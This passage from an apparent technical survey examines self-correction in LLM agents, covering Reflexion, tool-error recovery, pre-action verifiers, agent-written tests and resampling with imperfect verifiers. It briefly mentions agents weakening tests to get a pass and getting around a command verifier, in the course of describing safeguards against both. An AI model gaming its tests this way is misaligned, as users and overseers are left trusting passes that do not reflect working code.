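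Reflexion didn't help on WebShop, where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials on 100 requests because the agent showed no improvement and its reflections were not useful. The signal was again the benchmark's own judgement of the attempt. The agent can't tell from a wrong purchase which search would have found the right product. ALFWorld lists the places an agent can go, so ruling one out leaves fewer to try, whereas WebShop's search box accepts any query.

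### When tool results are themselves wrong

CRITIC and Reflexion mostly assume that tools work. To see how they fail in practice, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, collected 177,700 tool results from agents running on nine benchmarks. About 14% were errors, and they called for different responses:

| Failure | Share of errors | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Server unavailable | 33.6% | Wait and retry a limited number of times, then switch server |
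| Authentication or permission | 17.9% | Refresh the credentials or ask for access |
| Timeout | 14.7% | Check whether the action took effect before retrying |
| Resource missing | 10.5% | Look up the correct identifier |
| Invalid argument | 10.2% | Correct the argument |
| General execution error | 8.3% | Read the details, then choose a response |
| Rate limit | 4.5% | Slow down or combine requests |
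| Network connection | 0.3% | Treat as temporary at first |

Just over half of these errors can go away without any change to the call. Another 39% come from permissions, missing resources or invalid arguments, and agents often retry these calls unchanged even though that is pointless. The harness can recognise many of these cases from the status code and handle them without asking the model to reflect. Timeouts need more care because the original call may have succeeded. If a hotel booking times out, an agent that retries without checking could book two rooms.

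Agent-Reflex trains Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to recover from such failures. Dong and colleagues first built 557 simulated services and replaced each tool result with an error with probability 0.2. They ran nine models on the same tasks, paired successful attempts with failed ones, and had another model extract 1,170 recovery rules from the differences. One rule for a table database is to reread a record after updating it.

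The next stage turns failures into training examples. The harness restores the simulation to just before the first mistake, shows Qwen3-8B the relevant rule and lets it continue. If the task then succeeds, the continuation becomes a training example with the rule removed, so the model learns to recover without being shown it. In other examples, the task restarts from the beginning or a simulated user provides a correction.

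The last stage is reinforcement learning, with errors injected into a quarter of the attempts. Success or failure is a sparse signal for a long task, so the method adds one for each token. If the model wrote token $a$ after history $h$, and $\kappa$ is the recovery rule for that service, the training compares

$$\Delta = \log \pi(a \mid h, \kappa) - \log \pi(a \mid h)$$

where $\pi$ is the model's own probability. A positive $\Delta$ means that the rule makes the token more likely, and training reinforces such tokens more strongly.

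The trained model averaged 58.6 across five tool-use benchmarks, up from 40.2 for the original Qwen3-8B. Reflexion with the same model averaged 44.7, but on VitaBench, which has long delivery and travel-booking tasks, it scored 6.8, below the original model's 11.4. Dong and colleagues suggest that when a tool result looks normal but is wrong, a model critiquing its own failed attempt tends to restate the failed plan. On AgentNoiseBench, which corrupts tool results and user messages, Agent-Reflex scored 29.1, compared with 12.3 for the original model and 13.7 for Reflexion. The corrupted input threw Agent-Reflex off course in 28.5% of attempts, compared with 56.1% for the original model. Agent-Reflex also improved clearly on incomplete and misleading results, which come with no error code to warn the agent.

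Reflection accounts for only part of this improvement. Agent-World, which trains the same model on many simulated services without the recovery examples, reached 53.6 on the five benchmarks. On one half of AgentNoiseBench, Agent-Reflex scored 45.9 and the original model scored 20.2. Removing any single component of Agent-Reflex lowered its score, but never below 41.3. No variant removed all the reflective components at once, so their combined contribution is unknown. It is also unclear how much a frontier model would gain from this training.

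### Checking an action before it runs

Some mistakes can be detected before they happen because many actions have preconditions. A robot can't open a drawer it hasn't found, and a shell command fails if it uses an option that doesn't exist. A short program can check these preconditions without a model call. *SAGE* (2026), a planner for simulated household tasks, checks them with about 250 lines of hand-written rules and returns any violation to the model as a specific message. This led to more reliable corrections than open-ended self-critique.

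The benefit depends on how much task knowledge is built into the verifier. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) had two agents place objects in bins using clues divided between them. At each step, the harness sampled four candidate actions and took the first that the verifier accepted, without any reflection. For Llama 3.1-8B, checking only whether the move was physically possible raised the success rate from 58.7% to 65.7%. A verifier that also worked out what the agent's clues implied raised it to 89.3%. That verifier solved part of the puzzle for the agent, and a builder would have to write a new one for each kind of task. Checks of physical possibility are much easier to transfer, but they raised success by only 2 to 7 points across the four versions of the game.

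*Look Before You Leap* (2026) points out that checking a command before running it matters most when later tests would miss the error. The paper's verifier checks shell commands against the tools installed on the machine and abstains when the check is inconclusive. Abstaining reduces false failures but lets some bad commands through. The verifier is meant to catch honest mistakes and does not protect against an agent that tries to get around it.

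### When to trigger a reflection

A check written in code takes little enough compute to run before every action, but asking the model to reflect at every step can lengthen runs without correcting mistakes. In *ReFlect* (2026), models had to write a reflection after each observation, and most of the reflections were boilerplate saying that everything was on track. Only one of 60 runs with a Qwen model changed course, from one wrong answer to another, and none of the 60 Llama runs did. The reflections added 30% to 60% more text, and a quarter of the Llama runs hit the length limit before finishing.

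*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) compared ways of deciding when an agent should reflect, using GPT-4.1 on the 165 web-research tasks of the GAIA benchmark. The agent solved 92 tasks without reflection and 91 when it reflected at every step. When another model scored each step and triggered reflection only below a threshold, the agent solved 88, 86 or 93 tasks, depending on the threshold, with 93 at the strictest. The paper concludes that knowing when to reflect is important, but a lead of one task over no reflection could easily be due to chance. In the same study, the agent solved 104 tasks when it made four complete attempts at each and a model chose among them.

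Errors make a better trigger because a failed call shows the agent which step went wrong and often why. Finding the step isn't enough without the right diagnosis. In *BenchTrace* (2026), agents avoided repeating a failure significantly more often when they had detected, located and diagnosed it correctly, but locating the step with a wrong diagnosis was associated with doing worse. Errors also can't trigger reflection when a wrong result looks normal.

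Repeated actions can reveal some failures that produce no errors, such as when an agent keeps making valid moves without progress. The best evidence on how to use this signal comes from *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (dos Santos and Oliveira, 2026), which used simulated science experiments. The harness checked every action against the list of currently valid ones and called a model as critic only when the agent stagnated, at most three times per task. Success rose from 24.0% to 41.3%. The harness discarded about 20 actions per task and called the critic 1.35 times, so the validity check probably accounted for most of the gain, although the study didn't test it alone. Raising the limit to six critic calls cut the average score from 64.3 to 53.0, barely above the 51.7 of the agent with neither the check nor the critic. An agent that looks stuck may be partway through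 a useful sequence of actions, which an unnecessary intervention can disrupt.

Reflecting at the end of an attempt, as Reflexion does, lets the model use the whole record and the actual outcome. However, it requires a full attempt and a way to start again, and the model has to find the mistake in a long history. It also comes too late to prevent actions that can't be undone. *PreFlect* (2026) instead has a model review each plan against a list of known planning errors before the agent carries it out. An agent can also have more than one trigger for reflection. The phone-operating agent in *K^2-Agent* (2026) compares each action's result with the expected one, and analyses the full record only after a failed task.

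For most agents, a reasonable starting point is to check preconditions in code before every action, and to call the model when an error needs more than a retry or when the agent repeats itself. The initial limit on these calls should be two or three per task. End-of-task reflection is worth adding where the environment can reset and there is a more reliable way to check success than the model's own opinion.

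## Letting the agent write its own tests

A coding agent usually can't see the tests that will score its work, and for a new bug report they may not exist yet, so it often writes its own. If it misreads the task, the same mistake can then affect both the code and the tests. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bug that appears only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this condition will fix the ordinary case, write a test for that case and see it pass. The bug is still there, but the passing test looks like evidence that it is fixed. Asking for more tests may not help, because the agent can overlook the empty list every time.

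### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 60% of an agent's drafts are correct, and its tests pass 90% of the correct drafts and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 drafts:

| | Tests pass | Tests fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong drafts | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Of the 66 accepted drafts, 54 (82%) are correct. The other 12 are false passes, which the agent delivers without checking again. Of the 34 rejected drafts, 6 (18%) are correct. These are false failures, which the agent rewrites needlessly.

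In general, let $A$ be the share of drafts that are correct, $c$ the chance that a correct draft passes and $w$ the chance that a wrong one does. Then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{A\,c}{A\,c + (1-A)\,w}$$

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{A\,(1-c)}{A\,(1-c) + (1-A)\,(1-w)}$$

When $c = w$, the first formula reduces to $A$, so a pass gives no information. If the draft and the test share a misreading, a pass can even be evidence against the draft, as with the mistaken test for the median function, which accepts the faulty draft and rejects correct ones.

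Adding these quantities to the earlier formula for a round of revision shows when a loop built on such tests will help. If $R$ and $H$ now cover only the rejected drafts, as the shares of wrong ones fixed and correct ones broken, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-A)(1-w)\,R - A\,(1-c)\,H$$

With the numbers above, this is $0.28R - 0.06H$. If repairs fix 30% of the rejected wrong drafts and break 30% of the rejected correct ones, accuracy rises by 6.6 points. With the same tests and repairs, a model that starts at 95% accuracy loses 1.8 points, because the tests reject 9.5 correct drafts in every 100 and only 3.5 wrong ones. So as a model gets better at the task, tests of fixed quality eventually lower its accuracy, unless it learns to recognise a bad test.

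False passes also limit the gain. Even a perfect repairer could not take the first model above 88%, because 12 of its 40 wrong drafts pass the tests and never reach the repair step. Some kinds of error are also more likely to pass than others. Suppose half of the wrong drafts contain slips and half rest on a misreading, and the tests miss 10% of the first group and 50% of the second. The overall miss rate is still 30%, but misreadings make up five sixths of the false passes, and further tests from the same agent are least likely to catch them.

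### Reflexion on programming tasks

Reflexion, which retries a task with a written lesson from the last attempt, shows both kinds of error. For programming, Shinn and colleagues had GPT-4 write the tests. The harness discarded syntactically invalid tests and kept at most six, but this filter couldn't detect a wrong expected value. The loop ended when a program passed all the tests that were kept.

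| Benchmark | GPT-4, one attempt | Reflexion | Accepted programs that were wrong | Rejected programs that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80% | 91% | 1.4% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80% | 77% | 16.3% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60% | 68% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 71% | 75% | 16% | 51% |

GPT-4 started at 80% on both Python benchmarks. Using its own tests, it gained 11 points on HumanEval and lost 3 on MBPP. On HumanEval, programs that passed the tests were almost always correct. On MBPP, only 84% of them were, hardly better than the 80% GPT-4 achieved with no tests, and more than half of the rejected programs were also correct. Error rates alone don't determine the outcome, since GPT-4 gained 4 points on the Rust version of MBPP with similar rates. It started from a lower score there, and the Rust compiler returns detailed error messages that don't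 depend on the model's tests.

Shinn and colleagues regarded false failures as less of a problem than false passes, because a false pass ends the loop, whereas after a false failure the model might notice that the test is wrong and keep its program. This argument depends on the model noticing. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, also point out that Reflexion's evaluation ran the hidden tests on the code before repair. If a pass at that point counted as a success, the agent never had the chance to break a correct program, and the reported gains are larger than a user would see. Reflexion's absolute scores are also out of date, since GPT-4o reached 92.1% on HumanEval in a single attempt in the 2025 study.

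Shinn and colleagues also measured the effects of tests and reflection separately, using the 50 Rust problems from HumanEval. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of them. It solved 52% with reflection but no tests, 60% with tests but no reflection, and 68% with both. The drop to 52% fits what other studies found about intrinsic self-correction. Without tests, the agent had no way to tell when a program was finished, so it had to keep revising, and it damaged correct code.

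The other two results are weak evidence that tests are useless without reflection, because a difference of 0.08 on 50 problems is only four problems. Even if the full system solved four extra problems and lost none, a split that uneven would come up by chance one time in eight.

### When the expected output is wrong

Chen, Tao and colleagues tested the same idea more carefully in a 2025 study. Four models each wrote a program and ten tests per problem, then had up to two rounds of repair. In one version of the loop, the feedback described the final output, and the model received either only a verdict or a verdict with the failed test, its expected output and what the program returned.

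In the other version, the feedback described intermediate states. The harness ran the program on the input from each test and recorded the variables before and after each block of code. The model was shown this record but not the expected output or whether the test had passed, so it had to judge from the record whether the program was doing what the task required.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved after two rounds. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with about 80 times as many scoring tests, and LiveCodeBench is a set of competitive-programming problems.

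| Benchmark, model | First answer | Bare verdict | Verdict and failed test | Intermediate states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-4o | 87.8 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| HumanEval+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
| HumanEval+, Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 74.4 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o | 46.0 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.6 |
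| LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.8 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 56.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, Llama 3 70B | 30.2 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 30.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 35.8 | 34.7 | 32.0 | 36.4 |

On HumanEval+, every model did worse after repairing its code against its own tests. All four improved when given oracle tests, with Claude reaching 94.5%, so they could debug well enough. Showing the model the failed test also did more harm than telling it only that its code had failed, in seven of eight comparisons. In the Self-Debugging experiments, which used tests from the benchmarks, the more detailed feedback usually helped. When a test's expected output is wrong, showing it gives the model a specific wrong target. A model told only that its code failed can still reread the task and keep its program.

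On one HumanEval problem, for example, GPT-4o wrote a correct function, but one of the tests it wrote expected the answer 1 where the specification requires 4. When the model was shown the failure, it changed its correct interpretation of the task and rewrote the function to match the test. When it was given the program's intermediate states instead, it followed the function block by block, found that it behaved as described, and left it unchanged.

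The difference between the benchmarks is consistent with the arithmetic above. On HumanEval and MBPP, most first answers were right, and code that failed a self-written test was more often correct than wrong. On LiveCodeBench, where more first answers were wrong, failures more often reflected real errors in the code. GPT-4o's gain there came mainly from problems of medium difficulty, where the bare verdict raised its score from 33.1% to 40.0%.

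Most of the errors in the tests were in the expected outputs. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, 97.6% of the test inputs were valid and 89.8% of the expected outputs were correct, but only 59% of the ten-test suites were correct throughout. Across the four models and both basic benchmarks, the figure for whole suites ranged from 44% to 59%. (If errors fell independently, a suite of ten outputs that are each right 89.8% of the time would be fully correct only 34% of the time. The errors therefore cluster in certain problems, presumably the ones the model has misunderstood.)

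Writing 20 tests per problem instead of ten lowered the share of fully correct suites from 59% to 48%. It also lowered GPT-4o's score on the original HumanEval after one round of detailed feedback from 89.0% to 87.8%. When a program must pass every test, extra tests can catch more wrong programs, but they also raise the chance that a bad test will reject a correct one.

Feedback from intermediate states avoids the problem because it uses the test inputs, which the model gets right, and discards the expected outputs. But the benefit was small: three of the four models gained 0.6 points on HumanEval+, or one problem out of 164, and Claude lost 1.8. On LiveCodeBench, the gains were two to seven problems out of 450. It is safer to conclude that this feedback mainly avoids the damage and may improve results slightly.

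### Do current agents gain from writing tests?

In these experiments the harness always ran each program against the model's tests. An agent working in a real code repository can choose whether to write tests, and models differ greatly in how often they do. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. All the runs used mini-SWE-agent, whose standard prompt suggests testing edge cases and leaves the rest to the model.

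GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of tasks and created new test files in 2.4% of them. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created new test files in 97.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most, 74.4%, and created them in 83.6%. The models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show what effect the tests had. The count also excludes one-line checks and runs of the project's existing tests, so GPT-5.2 may still have checked its work.

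In the more useful part of the study, each model attempted the same 500 tasks again with changed instructions. Two models that did not always write tests were told to write at least one new test file, and two that usually wrote them were told not to.

| Model | Instruction | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the change, in points | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
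| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | No new tests | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | No new tests | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

The instructions changed how often the models wrote tests. GPT-5.2 went from writing no test file to writing at least one in 93% of tasks, and Kimi stopped writing them in 68%. Yet the number of tasks solved changed by only 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. With one run per condition, much of that is probably ordinary variation between runs.

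The tests may still have been useful. The intervals for Kimi and DeepSeek include a loss of about 6 points, which many builders would want to avoid. On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, it lost 49 solutions and gained 28. This is weak evidence of some benefit from testing, because the subset depends partly on what the agent did in the second run. Some of the original runs also used different software releases or API providers from the new ones. The study does show that any benefit is modest for these models, and that Kimi used about half of its input tokens to get it.

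The effect may be small partly because many of these files barely test anything. In all five models that wrote enough files to analyse, statements that print a value outnumbered assertions that check one. On tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 print statements and 5 assertions. The agents were largely using test files to see what the program does, much like the intermediate-state feedback in the 2025 study. This can help with diagnosis, but the model still has to decide whether the printed value is right.

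### Giving the tests to a separate agent

If the danger lies in one agent writing both the code and its test, an obvious response is to use two. Tao and colleagues built ExecCritic on this plan, with a test agent and a repair agent that work from the same issue in separate conversations:

1. Write: the test agent reads the issue and the unfixed code, but never sees a proposed patch. It submits a test, the exact command that runs it and a structured statement of the behaviour it checks.
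2. Qualify: the harness runs the test on the unfixed code, where it must fail. A failure caused by something like a missing dependency doesn't count. The test agent has five submissions to produce a test that qualifies.
3. Freeze: the harness keeps the first qualifying test fixed from then on. The repair agent can't change it, which also rules out weakening the test to get a pass, and can't read its source.
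4. Repair: the repair agent writes a first patch from the issue alone. The harness applies the patch to a clean copy of the project, runs the frozen test and returns the output. After a failure, the agent can revise the patch, at most five times, or submit it anyway if it thinks the test is wrong.
5. Stop: the first pass ends the loop. If the fifth revision also fails, the harness submits the latest patch. If no test qualified in step 2, it submits the first patch without any revision.

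The second step works because a test that already passes on the unfixed code can't detect the reported bug. But a test can fail on the unfixed code for an irrelevant reason, such as checking for behaviour that nobody requested. To measure how often this happened, Tao and colleagues also ran each test on the code with the project's real fix applied, where a good test should pass. They used this check only for training and evaluation, since a user with an open bug has no such fix.

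ExecCritic worked as intended on a Django issue that required an error whenever an argument called `real_apps` had the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only if the argument was non-empty, so it accepted an empty list. The frozen test supplied an empty list, expected an error and failed. The repair agent then changed the condition to `real_apps is not None`, which fixed the bug. A second reader of the issue had caught a case that a single agent might have missed in both the code and the test.

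On average, however, separating the roles was not enough. Both agents used Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved, averaged over three repair runs. "None" means the harness supplied no test, though the repair agent could still run its own checks in a shell.

| Source of the frozen test | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
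| None | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen, untrained | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen, trained to write tests | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Oracle | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The resolved rate fell from 61.2% to 57.3% with tests from an untrained copy of the same model, and rose by 4.1 points with tests from the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 22.2% of the untrained model's tests failed before the real fix and passed after it, compared with 87.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The 3.9-point loss is surprisingly small given how bad the untrained model's tests were. The safeguards probably limited the damage, because some tests never qualified and the repair agent could overrule the others.

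Training greatly improved the test agent. Learning from 5,000 recorded runs by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raised the share of good tests to 39.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2% by rewarding tests that failed before the real fix, passed after it, and correctly sorted up to eight other patches into right and wrong. All of the training was on Python, and the skill transferred unevenly to other languages. The share was 66.7% on Rust, 26.1% on C and 2.4% on Java.

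The repair agent trained separately, using one of the official tests as feedback. A patch that passed only that test earned a reward of 0.2, while one that also passed the full official suite earned 1.0 after revision, or 1.5 if it was right the first time. This large difference trains the agent to do much more than satisfy the visible test.

Together the two trained agents resolved 72.6% of issues, 11.4 points above the original 61.2%. Training the repair agent accounted for 7.1 points of that gain, bringing it to 68.3% with no supplied test, and the tests added the other 4.3. Tao and colleagues state that the comparison is not compute-matched. The full system also uses a test-writing run of up to 60 turns per issue, plus any revisions, which averaged 13 extra turns in the 120 runs that needed them. Nobody gave the repair agent the same amount of compute for more attempts, so it is unclear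 how much of the 4.3 points comes from the tests themselves.

The study also did not compare frozen tests with editable ones, or two agents with one agent doing both jobs. It therefore provides much stronger evidence that test quality matters than that independence matters. Two copies of a model can still misread an issue in the same way, even in separate conversations.

Most projects have a history of fixed bugs, so builders can run the same before-and-after check by asking the agent to write tests from old bug reports and counting how many fail on the code before the fix and pass after it. For the Qwen agents, tests did harm when 22% of them met this standard and helped when 62% did. The break-even point will vary with the repair agent, but a result near 22% is a good reason to leave the agent's tests out of the stopping rule.

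### Issues that need more than one test

A test can meet that standard and still check only part of the request. When GPT-5.6 Sol filled both roles, frozen tests raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the gain was only from 61.6% to 62.3%, although oracle tests raised the score to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that coverage explains the difference. The typical Pro issue has three official tests for the requested change, compared with one on Verified, while ExecCritic's test agent targets a single behaviour. The loop ends once the test passes, so anything the test doesn't cover gets no further attention.

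Guo and colleagues had found the same weakness before they built SWE-Doctor, the agent that studies failing tests under a debugger. Mini-SWE-agent normally writes its own test to reproduce the reported bug, and they replaced that step with one of three specialised test generators. With GPT-5.4 on 100 issues, the original agent solved 74, and the three modified versions solved 71, 71 and 73. Differences that small could be due to chance, but they show no sign of an improvement. Even with the most reliable generator, which produced good tests for 70 of the issues, the agent solved only two more of those 70 than the original did, and three fewer of the other 30.

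In one Django issue, a correct test led to an incomplete patch. The admin site displayed Chinese characters in JSON data as escape codes, both on the page for editing a record and on the page for viewing it, and separate code handled each page. The generated test covered only the editing page. The agent fixed that page, saw the test pass and submitted the patch. Nothing in the test's output could have shown that the viewing page still had the bug.

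SWE-Doctor therefore begins by listing every behaviour the issue asks for and writing a test for each. The agent receives the list and the debugger's findings as information about the bug, instead of an instruction to make the tests pass. Before submitting a patch, it has to check that it has dealt with each item on the list. On the bug-fixing issues in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Doctor's average resolution rate was 75.7%, only 2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent's, compared with the gain of almost 9 points on SWE-bench Pro. It also cost more per issue than mini-SWE-agent, at $0.43 against $0.23 on Verified and $0.64 against $0.52 on Pro.

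We would expect the larger gain on Pro if coverage is the problem, but there is little evidence for each part of the design. On 50 Pro issues, the full system solved 28. Replacing its set of tests with the output of a single-test generator lowered this to 23 or 24, and removing the debugger stage lowered it to 24, while mini-SWE-agent solved 22. Guo and colleagues conclude that the wider set of tests helps when the tests are good, and that the diagnosis helps when they are bad. The first conclusion rests on a difference of about one issue, and the second on a difference of about four.

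Listing the requirements is still worth copying because it is simple to add and addresses a failure that rerunning the same test won't reveal. The list should quote the issue where possible, so that someone can compare each test with the user's words and not just with the agent's interpretation.

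## Measuring how much the verifier's verdict contributes

Before crediting any gain to reflection, we need to know how far the verdict and the extra attempts would have gone without it.

### What retries achieve without reflection

If the verifier is perfect and each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, blind resampling succeeds within $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. An agent that is right half the time therefore has a 94% chance of success within four attempts.

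Real verifiers let some wrong answers through. As before, let $c$ be the chance that a correct draft passes and $w$ the chance that a wrong one does. Each attempt then passes with probability $s = pc + (1-p)w$, and the loop stops at the first pass. The chance that it delivers a correct answer within $k$ attempts is

$$S_k = \frac{pc}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^k\right)$$

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives this formula and extends it to mixtures of models. The bracket is the chance that anything passes, which approaches 1 as the attempts add up. The fraction in front is the chance that a pass is genuine, and more attempts don't change it, so it sets a ceiling. If $p$ is 50%, every correct draft passes and 20% of wrong drafts do too, the ceiling is $0.5/0.6$, or 83%:

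| Attempts allowed | Correct, perfect verifier | Correct, 20% of wrong drafts pass | Wrong answer delivered | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 75% | 70% | 14% | 16% |
| 4 | 94% | 81% | 16% | 3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 83% | 17% | 0% |

Four attempts get within about 2 points of the ceiling. After that, only a better verifier or a better model can help much.

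A verdict also adds little if the agent cannot try again. Iyengar examined this case on SWE-bench Verified, with a model judging each patch. Discarding the rejected patches lowered the resolved rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of them were correct and nothing replaced them.

The ceiling depends on the model too. With the same verifier, a model that is right 20% of the time can't get past 56% however often it retries, so a model that is right 60% of the time beats it with a single attempt. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed this with real models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier, then checked the programs that passed against the much larger HumanEval+ suite. Several weaker models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

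Stroebl and colleagues measured the chance that a passing program is wrong. Iyengar later measured the chance that a wrong program passes, which can be higher for a stronger model even when fewer of its passing programs are wrong. On HumanEval, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and a weak one 10%. At Iyengar's rates, about 3% of the strong model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. Because the strong model's mistakes are rarer but harder to catch, a builder who switches to a better model should measure the verifier again.

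### What the independence assumption hides

The formula assumes that every task is equally hard, but tasks vary in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If that were its chance on every problem, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The rates Iyengar measured for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

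Uneven difficulty also lowers the ceiling. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average is still 50%, but four attempts with a perfect verifier solve 67% of the tasks, down from 94% when all tasks are equally difficult. With the verifier that passes 20% of wrong drafts, the ceiling falls from 83% to 67%. The agent usually finishes easy tasks early, but on hard ones it keeps producing mostly wrong drafts until one passes, so the share of passing answers that are wrong rises from 17% after one attempt to 33% with unlimited attempts.

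Stroebl and colleagues observed the same rise on HumanEval, which matters when a false pass does damage. They gave each correct program a reward of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each false pass. When the penalty was 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though compute was free. With a large enough penalty, it was better not to use the model at all.

Adding a second model or more judge calls doesn't reliably solve the problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same MATH problems, so splitting the attempts between them gained only 1.6 points in Iyengar's analysis, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent. Model judges also miss many of the same errors. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority verdict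 of nine judge calls instead of a single call changed the success rate on MATH-500 by at most 0.3 points, but added up to 4.8 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

Reflection could be most useful on tasks that the model rarely solves. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, resampling without feedback will rarely help, and a reflection that raised the next attempt's chance of success to 10% would be valuable. If the model solves a task 90% of the time, a second attempt will usually succeed even without reflection, so a success after reflection is weak evidence that the reflection helped. The useful measure is how much reflection raises the chance of success over a fresh attempt at the same task.

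### Oracle stopping in the 2023 experiments

Much of the early enthusiasm for self-correction came from loops that used the answer key to decide when to stop. In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared revision with and without the answer key on GSM8K and also on CommonSenseQA, which has five-option multiple-choice questions, and HotpotQA, which the models answered from memory. The table shows accuracy in percent on the latter two benchmarks after up to two rounds of revision.

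| Benchmark, model | First answer | Revised, no oracle | Revised, oracle stops the loop | Random guesses, oracle stops the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 | – |
| CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 | 87.9 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 | – |
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 | – |
| CommonSenseQA, GPT-4 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 | 91.0 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 | – |

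The most striking results are GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA, where the same revision procedure raised accuracy by 13.9 points with the oracle and lowered it by 34 without it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards another option.

Huang and colleagues calculated the last column rather than measuring it experimentally. When the oracle rejects an answer, four options remain and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. If that guess fails, the next one is right a third of the time. Starting from 75.8%, guessing reaches 81.9% after one round and 87.9% after two, so GPT-3.5's revisions beat it by only 1.8 points. GPT-4's revisions did 5.5 points worse than guessing. The guesser has one advantage because it never repeats a rejected option.

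GSM8K questions are open-ended, so the model had no short list of options to guess from. If GPT-3.5's attempts had been independent and all the problems equally hard, two more tries with the oracle would have raised accuracy to 98.6%, far above the 84.3% it reached with revision. Some problems were presumably too hard for the model, but seeing its first answer may also have kept it from finding a different one. Testing these explanations would require resampling with the same oracle, without showing the model its earlier answers.

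There is a general reason why oracle loops look so good. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, model what happens over many rounds. Let $R$ again be the share of wrong answers that a round fixes and $H$ the share of right answers that it breaks. If both stay constant, the accuracy after $t$ rounds is

$$A_t = U - (1-H-R)^t\,(U - A_0), \qquad U = \frac{R}{R+H}$$

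With repetition, accuracy settles at $U$ wherever it started. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, Zhang measured $R$ at 35% and $H$ at 19%, which gives a limit of about 65%. An oracle sets $H$ to zero, which raises the limit to 100% with $R$ unchanged, so the loop can reach perfect accuracy without the model getting any better at finding or fixing its mistakes. The formula fitted five-round experiments on eight models well, but those experiments used intrinsic self-correction, not external tests.

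### Repair compared with fresh drafts

In programming, the natural alternative to repairing a failed program is to draft a new one and run the same tests on it. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods, allowing each the same number of programs. The repair system drafted several programs, ran the tests, had the model explain each failure and then generated repairs. The baseline generated only fresh drafts.

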